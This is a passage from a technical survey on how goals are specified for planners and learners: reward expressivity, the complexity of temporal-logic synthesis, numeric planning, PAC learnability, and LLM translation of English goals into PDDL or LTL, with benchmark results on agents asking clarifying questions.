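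The discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly found in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that some rational preferences require a second signal that multiplies future rewards. They also point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, since the reward can be 1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But such a reward function already contains the whole policy, as the scoring function for the shuttling robot does.

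The five axioms depend on how Bowling and colleagues connect rewards to preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats that connection as a separate set of assumptions and leaves a full study of the alternatives to future work. It also notes that there are more choices when rewards don't have to be Markov.

### Seventeen ways to write an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms, or ways to write an objective. Each formalism ranks the policies in an environment. For a formalism $X$ and an environment $E$, let $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ be the set of all rankings that objectives written in $X$ can produce. Then $X$ is at least as expressive as $Y$ if

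$$\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)\supseteq\mathrm{Ord}_Y(E)\quad\text{for every finite environment }E.$$

They settled all 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that choose actions based on the current state. The 17 include Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, where a policy's value is the probability that its trajectory satisfies a formula, and limit-average reward, the undiscounted long-run average reward per step.

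Four small tasks separate these formalisms. The first three are versions of Subramani and colleagues' examples, and the fourth is the lamp task.

- *Staying.* The robot can wait in the hall or leave for good through a one-way door. The owner wants it to stay for ever and considers any steady chance of leaving as bad as leaving at once.
- *Detour.* The robot reaches the office through either the store or the kitchen and then stays there for ever. The owner prefers the store.
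- *Colors.* The robot stands still and shows a green, amber or red light for ever. Green is best, amber second and red worst.
- *Lamp.* The lamp must be lit on leaving exactly one of two rooms.

| Task | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | no | no | yes | yes |
| Detour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Colors | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lamp | no | yes | yes | no |

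In the staying task, suppose the reward is 1 for every step that starts in the hall, with $\gamma=0.9$. Staying for ever gets a discounted total of 10, and leaving at once gets 1. A robot that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step gets 9.91, but the owner ranks it equal to one that leaves at once. No other reward fixes this, because a tiny change in the policy changes a discounted total by only a tiny amount. Reward machines have the same limitation. The LTL formula "always in the hall", however, is true with probability 1 if the robot stays and 0 if it has a fixed nonzero chance of leaving at each step. The limit averages of the reward are also 1 and 0.

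Limit averages fail on the detour because a single early step makes no difference to an infinite average. LTL fails on the colors because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when nothing is random it can sort the three policies into only two classes. On the lamp task, a limit average adds up the rewards for the two rooms just as a Markov reward does, so the same contradiction arises.

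Subramani and colleagues prove the stronger claim that reward machines, LTL, limit-average reward and two other formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. Combining tasks gives examples for the three formalisms in the table. Only LTL can express "go through the store, then stay in the hall forever, with no steady chance of leaving". Only reward machines can rank three early detours. Only limit averages can express the staying task with two exits, one worse than the other, where any steady chance of using an exit is as bad as using it at once.

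Some formalisms include all three. One of them uses an arbitrary function to give each trajectory a number, and a policy's value is the average of that number. Even this can't express "the errand must succeed with a probability of at least 50%, and more than that adds nothing". This rule treats policies with success rates of 90% and 60% as equally good. But if a fair coin decides between each of these policies and one that succeeds 20% of the time, the rates become 55% and 40%. Only the first meets the threshold, so the rule violates the independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues concede that someone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may see little to gain from anything more expressive than functions of trajectories.

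The most expressive formalism lists the ranking of policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no formalism at the top of their diagram is tractable to optimize in general, but they didn't study tractability. Some of their equivalences also depend on unlimited precision. For example, an arbitrary function of a single discounted total is as expressive as an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory. The proof chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different total, so that the function can recover the trajectory from its total, but computers can't distinguish infinitely many totals.

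Whether one formalism contains another also depends on what counts as a goal. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) treats reward machines as subsuming both LTLf and regular expressions. This is right if a goal is a set of finite trajectories, since an automaton can recognize any set that a regular expression can describe. Over infinite trajectories, neither reward machines nor LTL contains the other. A reward machine with two states can subtract 1 whenever Wolper's lamp is off at an even step, so exactly the trajectories that meet his goal score 0, and LTL can't define that set. LTL can require infinitely many visits to the office, but a reward machine with a discounted total can't, because that total depends almost entirely on the early steps.

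Other researchers combine formalisms. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers learning from long-run average reward, both for goals that automata define over infinite trajectories and for numerical goals. For the numerical goals, it uses reward machines with random transitions.

### A partial order

For goals that a trajectory either meets or misses, the languages from lists of facts up to LDLf form a chain in which each contains the one before. Once goals can rank outcomes, the languages no longer form a single chain. Suppose one search process accepts LTL formulas and another accepts reward machines. An owner who tolerates no steady chance of leaving the hall needs the first, and an owner who ranks three colors needs the second. Comparing processes by goal language works only if one language contains the other, so it can't rank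 these two. Counting goals doesn't help, because both processes accept infinitely many. A process that accepts both kinds of goal would rank above both.

The incomparability of two formalisms may not matter much in practice, because the definition covers every environment and a single artificial one is enough to separate them. Suppose the robot works for a day and has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the hall at each step. Few owners would care that a reward function treats it almost the same as a robot that never leaves.

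The order also depends on whether policies can use memory. A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often it uses each transition, with later uses discounted. If policies look only at the current state, two of them with the same measure can differ only in states that they never visit. A formalism that can rank these measures in any way is therefore near the top of the diagram, far above reward machines, and the only rankings it can't express are those that depend on behavior in unvisited states. Once policies can use memory, it can no longer express everything that reward machines can, because a reward machine can give different rewards to two policies with the same occupancy measure. The errand requires memory in the original four rooms, so the comparison for policies with memory applies there. Subramani and colleagues' table for such policies is still incomplete, although every failure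 they proved for memoryless policies carries over.

Finally, their definition holds the environment fixed. If a front end may add the reward machine's state to the environment, as a translator does with the automaton for the errand, any reward machine becomes a Markov reward on the larger environment. A learner that accepts new environments and Markov rewards can therefore handle every goal that a reward machine can express. This method fails for the staying task when the discount is fixed and below 1, because no finite addition to the state removes the problem with tiny probabilities. Without a discount, the owner can simply subtract 1 when the robot leaves, because a robot with any steady chance of leaving, however small, eventually loses the full point.

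## What richer goals cost in computation

A translator can turn a temporal goal into a final-state goal, but the planner still has to solve the translated problem. Complexity theory measures how hard a type of problem is by how fast the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length $n$ of the problem's description. A short description can cover a large environment, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts give about a million states. Five complexity classes matter here, with $p$ standing for some polynomial.

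- P: problems that a program can solve in time $p(n)$.
- PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with memory $p(n)$, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: problems that a program can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$.
- 2EXPTIME: problems that a program can solve in time $2^{2^{p(n)}}$.
- Undecidable problems: no program gives the right answer in every case.

The complete problems of a class are the hardest problems in it. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no exponential-time algorithm. Almost everyone expects PSPACE to contain problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

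### Goals against environments

The table below shows how much computation it takes to decide whether a plan exists. *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi) covers environments that the robot can only partly observe, such as a building where it can't tell from the hall which doors are locked. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) reviews known results on environments with numeric quantities, such as an amount of fuel.

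| Environment | Final-state goals | Pure-past LTL goals | LTLf goals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti |
| uncertain outcomes, visible state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti |
| uncertain outcomes, partly hidden state | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi; the pure-past entry follows from the translation by De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti |
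| several numeric variables | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | Helal and Lakemeyer; temporal goals include final-state goals |

When actions have deterministic outcomes, the argument that puts Nebel's twelve languages in PSPACE also covers LTLf goals. The extra information the program has to store, the part of the goal that remains to be satisfied, fits in polynomial memory.

When outcomes are uncertain, the program must check that a good continuation exists after every outcome, not just along a single trajectory. This raises the complexity of final-state goals to EXPTIME, and LTLf goals add another exponential.

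If part of the state is hidden, even final-state goals incur the second exponential, because the robot has to track the set of states it might be in, and $2^n$ states have $2^{2^n}$ subsets. Using the same construction for LTLf goals would add a third exponential, but De Giacomo and Vardi avoid it by building an automaton that leaves out the facts the robot can't see.

A process that accepts LTLf goals has a richer goal language than one that accepts only final states as goals, in any environment. But by this measure, the richer goals require more computation only when outcomes are uncertain and the state is visible.

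### Where the double exponential comes from

Suppose the robot watches a panel of $n$ lamps. At every step, a hostile player sets the lamps as it likes, and the robot may stop at any time. The goal is to stop when the panel shows a pattern that it has shown before. LTLf can express this with a formula whose length grows only in proportion to $n$:

$$\mathsf{F}\Bigl(\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{true}\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_i\leftrightarrow\mathsf{F}(\mathit{final}\wedge p_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

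It requires some step before the last at which every lamp is already in the state it will have at the end.

A deterministic automaton for this goal must record in its state which patterns have appeared. If two histories differ in their sets of patterns, some pattern belongs to one set and not the other. If that pattern comes up next and the robot stops, one history succeeds and the other fails, so the automaton must be in different states after the two histories. With $n$ lamps there are $2^n$ patterns and $2^{2^n}$ sets of patterns. Three lamps give 256 sets, and five lamps give about 4.3 billion.

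If the robot set the lamps itself, it could choose the final pattern in advance and remember only that one. A hostile player makes this impossible, because the robot can't predict which earlier pattern will come back.

Pure-past LTL doesn't reduce the computation this goal needs. A pure-past formula has an automaton at most exponential in the formula's length, so a pure-past formula for the panel goal must be exponentially long. Pure-past LTL and LTLf can define the same goals, but the lower complexity in the table for pure-past LTL is an advantage only for goals that it can state briefly. Complexity relative to formula length is therefore an unreliable way to compare languages that differ in how concise they are.

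The panel shows why the standard method can need a huge automaton, but another method might avoid building one. In 2018, De Giacomo and Rubin claimed to prove that no method can avoid the double exponential in general. Aminof and colleagues found an error in the proof, which assumed that no trajectory of a plan visits the same state twice. That holds for policies without memory but not in general. In the errand, for example, the robot goes through the hall twice.

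In their own proof, the planner must write out a computation of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape. The tape has $2^n$ cells, and the planner and the hostile player take turns choosing the machine's next move. After each move, the planner writes out the whole tape again, and the hostile player names one cell by its $n$-digit binary number. The goal requires that this cell follow correctly from the previous copy of the tape.

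A polynomial-length formula can express that check because the check compares only $n$ digits. The hostile player may name any cell, so the planner can guarantee the goal only by copying all $2^n$ cells correctly. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, and machines of this type can solve every problem in 2EXPTIME. The same small environment works for every machine and input, so the difficulty comes entirely from the goal.

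Other notions of success don't reduce this computation time. Pistore and Vardi give an algorithm that covers all eight of their sequences of turns in doubly exponential time, which is the best possible because strong plans alone require it. The time is also doubly exponential in the size of the goal if every outcome of an action must recur whenever the robot keeps trying that action in the same state. Under that assumption, the algorithm from Aminof and colleagues takes nondeterministic exponential time in the size of the environment, and they leave open whether deterministic exponential time is enough.

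### Long goals and large environments

*Reactive synthesis* is the problem of constructing a program that meets a logical specification however its environment behaves. Church posed a version of it in 1957. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, and De Giacomo and Vardi showed the same for LTLf in 2015. *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2019) treats synthesis and planning with uncertain outcomes as the same two-player game, in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the outcomes. A planning problem becomes a game if the environment's rules determine which moves are legal, and a game becomes a planning problem if the program's moves are treated as actions and the environment's replies as uncertain outcomes.

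The game keeps the environment and the goal apart, which makes it possible to measure their costs separately. Suppose the goal is an LTL formula of length $m$ and the environment has $k$ facts. Leaving out constants, the formula's automaton has up to $2^{2^m}$ states, each labeled with one of $2^m$ priorities that determine which infinite runs succeed. Combined with the environment, this gives $N=2^{2^m}\cdot 2^k$ positions, and a standard algorithm solves the game in roughly $N^{2^m}$ steps:

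$$N^{2^m}=\bigl(2^{2^m}\cdot 2^{k}\bigr)^{2^m}=2^{\,4^m+k\,2^m}.$$

This is polynomial in the number of environment states, $2^k$, for a fixed goal, and doubly exponential in the length of the goal for a fixed environment.

LTLf goals are simpler because their automata don't need priorities. The errand's automaton has four states, so in a building with a million rooms the search covers at most four million pairs of room and automaton state, and doubling the rooms doubles the pairs. But each lamp added to the panel goal squares the number of automaton states, even if the rest of the environment stays the same.

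The next table separates the two costs for environments with uncertain outcomes and visible states.

| Goals | Same goal, growing environment | Same environment, growing goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| final state | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti |
| GR(1) | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | Camacho and colleagues |
| PDDL3 constraints | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial, if only a fixed number of constraints mention numbers of steps | Camacho and colleagues |
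| pure-past LTL | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti |
| LTLf and LTL | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Camacho and colleagues |

The middle column is the same in every row, so for any fixed goal, the growth of computation with environment size is in the same class whether the goal is to reach a room or to satisfy a temporal formula.

The polynomial entries occur because a fixed environment has only finitely many different final-state goals, so a longer formula takes longer to read but not longer to solve. In the four rooms, for example, every final-state goal picks out one of 16 sets of rooms, however long its formula is. LTLf can express infinitely many different goals even in a fixed environment, because it can require any number of visits in any order.

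### What GR(1) gives up

GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), is a fragment of LTL that Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006. Its formulas have the form

$$\bigwedge_i\mathsf{GF}\,\alpha_i\;\rightarrow\;\bigwedge_j\mathsf{GF}\,\beta_j,$$

where each $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ is a Boolean formula about one state. For example, "if the office door opens again and again, the robot visits the office and the store again and again" is a GR(1) goal. The robot can work through the $\beta_j$ in rotation, so it only has to remember which one is next. The cost is exponential in the number of variables instead of doubly exponential. The original method for adding the game's rules to the formula sometimes reported that a solvable specification had no solution, until Klein and Pnueli corrected it in 2010.

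A GR(1) goal has only one "if". A robot's owner may want it to keep visiting the office if the office door keeps opening, and to keep visiting the kitchen if the kitchen bell keeps ringing. Merging both into one GR(1) formula gives "if the door keeps opening and the bell keeps ringing, keep visiting both rooms". The robot can then ignore the bell and still satisfy the formula if the office door stays shut for good.

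In practice, GR(1) covers more goals than its form suggests. Maoz and Ringert showed in 2015 that GR(1) solvers can handle further goals by adding one variable per automaton state, much as a planning translator adds automaton facts to the environment. Camacho and colleagues report that this covers 54 of the 56 patterns in a 1999 catalog of industrial specifications. Judged by goal language alone, a solver for full LTL is far more general than a GR(1) solver, but an engineer who writes specifications like those in the catalog would gain only two patterns from it.

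GR(1) is less useful on finite trajectories, where "again and again" means "at the last step". Camacho and colleagues point out that every GR(1) formula therefore reduces to a final-state goal. They suggest *request-response* goals instead, of the form $\mathsf{G}(\alpha\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\beta)$, such as "whenever the bell rings, visit the kitchen afterwards". These can express more than final-state goals can, but remain in EXPTIME.

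PDDL3's trajectory constraints include request-response goals and are no harder. Constraints such as *always*, *sometime*, *sometime-before* and *at-most-once* can be joined with "and" but not nested. The stricter form of the errand needs three: *sometime* visit the office, visit the store *sometime-before* the office, and *always* stay out of the kitchen. The constraints that don't specify numbers of steps have automata of two to five states, so the double exponential never arises. The ban on nesting excludes goals like the panel formula, which has one "eventually" inside another.

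### Complexity classes and actual solvers

A complexity class describes the hardest goals of each length, which people rarely write. Baier and McIlraith's robot goals, for example, needed only small automata.

Two problems in the same complexity class can also differ greatly in practical difficulty. LTL and LTLf synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete, but Shufang Zhu, a synthesis researcher, describes the available LTL algorithms as much more difficult in practice. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) attributes LTLf's advantage to its use of ordinary automata on finite sequences, because the known methods for making them deterministic perform well. The paper describes the resulting synthesis tools as more scalable than any before them in reactive synthesis.

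Planners show similar gaps in performance within one complexity class. Every problem in Plan4Past's tests was in PSPACE, yet the same planner solved more than twice as many of them with Plan4Past's translation as with Torres and Baier's. Planners also differed on the translated soft-goal problems from the 2008 planning competition. Finding out which goals a process can solve requires testing it on goals that people want to achieve, since the class only bounds how badly it may do on untested goals.

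### Numbers

In *simple numeric planning*, actions add fixed amounts to numeric variables, and conditions compare weighted sums of the variables with constants. For example, driving might require at least five liters of fuel and use up five. Helmert showed in 2002 that planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general, even when the goal is only to reach a state.

As Helal and Lakemeyer describe his argument, he simulates a simple computer with two counters that can grow without limit. Such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Two numeric variables hold the counters, and ordinary facts record which instruction comes next. The planning goal is for the program to halt, and no program can decide in every case whether another program halts.

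Later work located the boundary between decidable and undecidable problems quite precisely. With one numeric variable and no facts, the problem is decidable, and with three it is undecidable. Gnad and colleagues proved in 2023 that two numeric variables and a single yes-or-no fact are enough for undecidability. Helal and Lakemeyer settled the remaining case by proving that the problem is decidable with two numeric variables and no facts. They represent the state as a point on a grid and use the actions' preconditions as lines that cut the grid into finitely many regions, within each of which the same actions are always possible. A plan may be able to leave a region at infinitely many points, but these points form finitely many evenly spaced rows, so a search can handle whole rows at once. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* notes that with more variables, the problem stays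 undecidable even if each condition mentions only one variable.

When planning is undecidable, a planner that tries all plans in order of length will still find a plan if one exists. But no planner can always recognize when there is none, so the search may never end on problems without a solution.

Counting alone doesn't make planning undecidable. Planning with Lauer and colleagues' unordered task networks stays in PSPACE, although their actions change counters without ever testing them. Helmert's undecidability construction depends on actions whose preconditions test the counters, and those actions are part of the environment rather than the goal language. In such an environment, restricting a process to destination goals doesn't make planning easier.

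### Learning from experience

A planner knows the environment's rules, but a reinforcement learner has to discover them by trial and error. The usual guarantee for a learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After a number of steps known in advance, the learner must return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

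Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal allows this guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trajectory meets the goal. "Be in the office at step ten" satisfies this condition, but "eventually reach the office" and "never enter the kitchen" do not.

To see why, suppose the hall has two buttons and the robot must press one at every step. One button is harmless, and the other opens a trapdoor with probability $1/N$ on each press. The goal is to stay in the hall forever. Always pressing the harmless button succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the other succeeds with probability 0. But even after $N$ presses of the faulty button, there is about a 37% chance that the trapdoor has never opened. Whatever number of steps the guarantee allows, $N$ can be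 so large that the two buttons almost certainly look the same throughout.

If the goal only requires staying in the hall for ten steps, the faulty button lowers the chance of success by at most $10/N$. When $N$ is large, the loss from choosing that button is within the tolerance, and when $N$ is small, a moderate number of trials reveals the fault.

A user can therefore recover the guarantee by changing the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-learning Objectives Are Pac-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the guarantee to objectives for which an early part of the trajectory determines the value to any desired accuracy, and a program can compute how long that part must be. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With a discount of 0.9, for example, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total. But a robot with a discounted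 objective will take a small, steady risk of falling through the trapdoor, as in the staying task.

The alternative is to keep the LTL goal and give up the deadline. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates such goals into long-run average rewards while preserving the optimal policies. Discounted rewards can't do this, and neither can long-run average rewards that depend only on the latest step. Suppose the robot may wait in the hall or make a trip to the store, and the goal is to visit the store exactly once. A robot that makes one trip and then waits forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves, because a single trip doesn't affect an infinite average, so any such reward that makes the first policy optimal also makes the second optimal.

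A reward machine with three states solves the problem. It counts store visits as none, one, or more, and gives a reward of 1 for every step while the count is one. The paper shows that a reward machine of this type exists for every LTL goal. Translating a goal this way requires knowing the environment's states and actions, but not the outcome probabilities.

The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems, and proves that its policies converge to the best one for any LTL goal. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and the robot in the hall may still be pressing the wrong button at any given time.

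## Goals stated in natural language

English can state more goals than the goal languages covered so far. Any LTLf formula or reward machine can be read aloud as an English sentence, though a clumsy one, and English can also state goals that nobody has formalized, such as "tidy the office". But unlike those languages, English has no rules that determine which trajectories satisfy a goal. It therefore lacks *determinacy*, the degree to which a goal specification settles, for every trajectory, whether it counts as success.

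### Three ways to tidy an office

Suppose a letter and a newspaper lie on the office floor. The office has a shelf, and the store has a recycling bin. The robot can go through a door, pick up one paper at a time, and put it down in any room, on the shelf, or in the bin. Each row of the table is a reasonable reading of "tidy the office".

| Reading | What must be true at the end | Shortest plan from the hall |
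|---|---|---|
| Put everything away | letter on shelf $\wedge$ newspaper on shelf | 5 actions |
| Keep what matters | letter on shelf $\wedge$ newspaper in bin | 7 actions |
| Clear the room | $\neg$(letter in office) $\wedge$ $\neg$(newspaper in office) | 7 actions |

No single plan satisfies more than one of these readings. A planner can solve each of them, but for two of the three it will return a perfect plan for something the owner didn't mean. The third reading is a bad formula even for an owner who wants the room cleared, because its shortest plan drops the letter on the hall floor and stops in the hall with the newspaper still in the gripper.

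Suppose each of two papers ends up on the office floor, on the shelf, on the hall floor or in the bin, ignoring the gripper and the kitchen. There are then 16 possible arrangements. All three readings reject ten of them, including the original mess, and they disagree about the other six. If the owner must mean one of the three, the sentence rules out those ten but doesn't guarantee that any of the other six is a success.

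Sometimes a goal leaves a detail open because any choice is acceptable. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well language models translate English planning problems into PDDL, uses the example "make a tower of height 3". The sentence doesn't specify the blocks, and any three will do. A formal language can express this indifference exactly, by joining all the acceptable towers with "or". The owner of the office does care whether the letter goes in the bin, but hasn't mentioned it. Whoever interprets a sentence has to tell these two cases apart, and often the words alone aren't enough.

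### Dijkstra's objection and controlled English

In a 1978 note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation helps people rather than burdening them. A formal text only has to obey a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a lot of nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in one's native language. He also denied that an English interface would just move work from the person to the machine, because a bad interface can give both of them more to do. An owner who spells out in English exactly which paper goes where, and what the robot must not do on the way, ends up with a text that is longer than the formula and harder to check.

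Dijkstra expected machines that accept ordinary language to be as hard to use as to build. He was writing about programs, but his argument also applies to goals. People have since built such machines, and how hard they are to use is still an open question.

*Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers* (Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, 2008) describes a system whose users write goals in a small, fixed part of English. Each sentence pattern corresponds to one LTL formula, and an algorithm builds a robot controller from the formulas. In a language of this type, "always avoid the kitchen" could be a legal sentence with one meaning, while the system would reject "tidy the office" instead of guessing what it means. Users can read the goals without knowing any logic, but they have to learn which sentences are allowed and can't state goals that the patterns don't cover.

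### Translating the sentence for a solver

Large language models, neural networks trained to continue text, made it possible to drop the fixed patterns. In one common design, a language model turns the user's sentence into a formal goal, and an ordinary solver does the search. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with the planner Fast Downward.

1. GPT-4 receives an English description of the problem, together with one worked example from the same domain, and writes a PDDL file listing the objects, the starting state and the goal.
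2. The planner searches for a plan, using a description of the available actions that a human expert has written beforehand.
3. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

They compared this with asking GPT-4 for a plan directly, on 20 problems in each of seven domains. The table counts any correct plan, optimal or not.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans by itself | GPT-4 translates, planner searches |
|---|---|---|
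| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building structures | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tires | 15% | 90% |

Most of the remaining failures came from the first step. In the floor-tile domain, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are connected, so no plan existed. Without the worked example, the translations failed in every domain.

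Liu and colleagues also used the system on a real robot to tidy a home. The user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can. The planner found a route with a cost of 22, compared with 31 for GPT-4's own plan. But the user had already decided where each object belonged, which is the difficult part of tidying.

A translation that leaves out a tile connection is easy to catch, because the planner finds no plan, but one that is valid PDDL and has a plan can still state the wrong problem, which is much harder to notice. Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium to detect these cases. It has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from three simple domains, and an algorithm that checks whether two PDDL problems are the same apart from the names of the objects. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% were correct.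 Some errors were in notation rather than meaning, since models often declared types for objects in domains that don't use types.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, added more checks. Their system accepts a translation only if it parses, uses the domain's vocabulary correctly, has a plan that passes an independent validator, and is judged faithful to the English text by a language model. If a check fails, the translator gets feedback and can try again, for up to three attempts in total. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini both to translate and to judge.

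*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a similar experiment with LTL formulas. Its system combines a neural translator with grammar rules that keep the output well-formed, and automatic checks test whether the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial.

| Task | Translator | Passed the automatic checks | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| Planetarium, with an example and retries | GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 41.7% |
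| PDDL problems with durations or numbers, with an example and retries | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| LTL formulas | special-purpose system | 86.2% | 27.8% |

In the last row, at least 58% of all outputs passed every automatic check but were not equivalent to the intended formula. The third row overstates the problem, because Rosa and colleagues required an exact match apart from the names, and a reasonable version of the task can fail that test. So they also compared 24 outputs with the English text by hand. The language model's verdict agreed with theirs in 13 cases, hardly better than chance. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones.

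Retries can make a translation worse. On problems about depots, logistics and satellites, they raised the share of accepted translations from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. The feedback comes from the checks, so it pushes the translator towards translations that pass them.

Some of this may be due to weak models. GPT-4.1-mini is small, and the general-purpose models used as baselines in *NeuroNL2LTL* date from 2024 (the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched 15.4%). But Rosa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and found the same overall pattern of high acceptance and variable matching. The descriptions in their tests are also fairly formal and close to the PDDL they should produce, so "Tidy the office" would be a harder input than any of them.

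**Temporal goals.** Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, asked five experts for sentences about sequences of events that a machine would find hard to translate into LTL. The experts wrote 36, each with its intended formula. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that $b$ holds now or one step later, and the system understood that $b$ holds exactly two steps later:

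$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(a\rightarrow(b\vee\mathsf{X}b)\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathsf{G}(a\rightarrow\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}b).$$

In the four rooms, let $a$ be "the bell rings" and $b$ "the robot is in the kitchen". The robot goes through a door at every step. If the bell rings while the robot is in the hall, the robot can be in the kitchen one step later but not two, so it can satisfy only the expert's version. If the bell rings while the robot is in the office, it needs two steps to reach the kitchen, so it can satisfy only the system's version.

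The first translation was right for 16 of the 36 sentences (44.4%). Cosler and colleagues' system also shows which words each part of the formula comes from, and lets the user correct a part and run the translation again. After at most three rounds of correction, 31 were right (86.1%). Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves, using the experts' formulas as the standard, so the result shows what the interface allows more than what a typical user would achieve. A user who can't read LTL couldn't make the same corrections.

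*LTLGuard* (2026) tests a 14-billion-parameter open model on the same difficult sentences. It restricts the output to valid formulas and adds relevant examples to the prompt, which helps most when the model has little prior knowledge of LTL.

Users can also check a formula without reading it by looking at examples of what it allows. An office owner who saw a plan that leaves the letter in the hall would reject the third reading at once. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies trajectories that satisfy the intended goal and others that violate it, so a system can test its translation against them. In the same paper, accuracy fell severely when a translator had to connect the words to objects in a concrete environment instead of producing a formula with abstract letters.

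Translation is also less reliable for harder goals. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) measured how often language models translated a sentence correctly without examples. They succeeded less often when the shortest equivalent formula was longer, had more deeply nested temporal operators or had a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor. So temporal goals with large automata, which take a solver more computation, are also the ones a translator is most likely to get wrong.

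### One model that reads and acts

In the other design, a language model reads the instruction and chooses actions itself, without a formal goal. It might run a command or tap a button on a phone, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Such a system is called an agent. It can take on goals that no planner's language can express, but nobody can inspect its interpretation of the goal before it starts.

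According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which classifies the answers of research agents, an agent given an incomplete instruction can ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or not notice that anything is missing. In the office example, asking whether paper may leave the room would separate the first reading from the other two, and asking whether to keep the letter would separate those two.

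*LHAW* (2026) measures how much agents gain from asking the user questions. It removes information from the instructions for long tasks and runs agents with and without a tool for asking. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% with the full instructions, 47% with the shortened ones, and 78% with the shortened ones and the tool, so asking recovered a little more than half of the loss. On a set of programming tasks, the tool raised GPT-5.2's score by 22 points to 91% but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 79% either way. GPT-5.2 also asked the most questions on every set of tasks, and each question takes up the user's time.

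*AmbiBench* (2026) found something similar for agents that operate a phone. With detailed instructions, one of the stronger agents completed 65.2% of the tasks. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, success rates fell sharply for every agent that couldn't ask for clarification, and some agents that were weaker at carrying out tasks overtook stronger ones because they could ask.

Questions help less when the missing information is a constraint than when it is part of the goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. When part of the goal was missing or ambiguous, the estimated success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, completion rose by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints by 4.5. The estimates come from matched runs with complete instructions, not from real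 conversations. The difference makes sense because a missing constraint may not stop the agent. If the owner of the four rooms forgets to say where the robot should go, the robot is stuck and has a reason to ask, but if the owner forgets to say "never enter the kitchen", the robot can finish the errand without learning of the rule.

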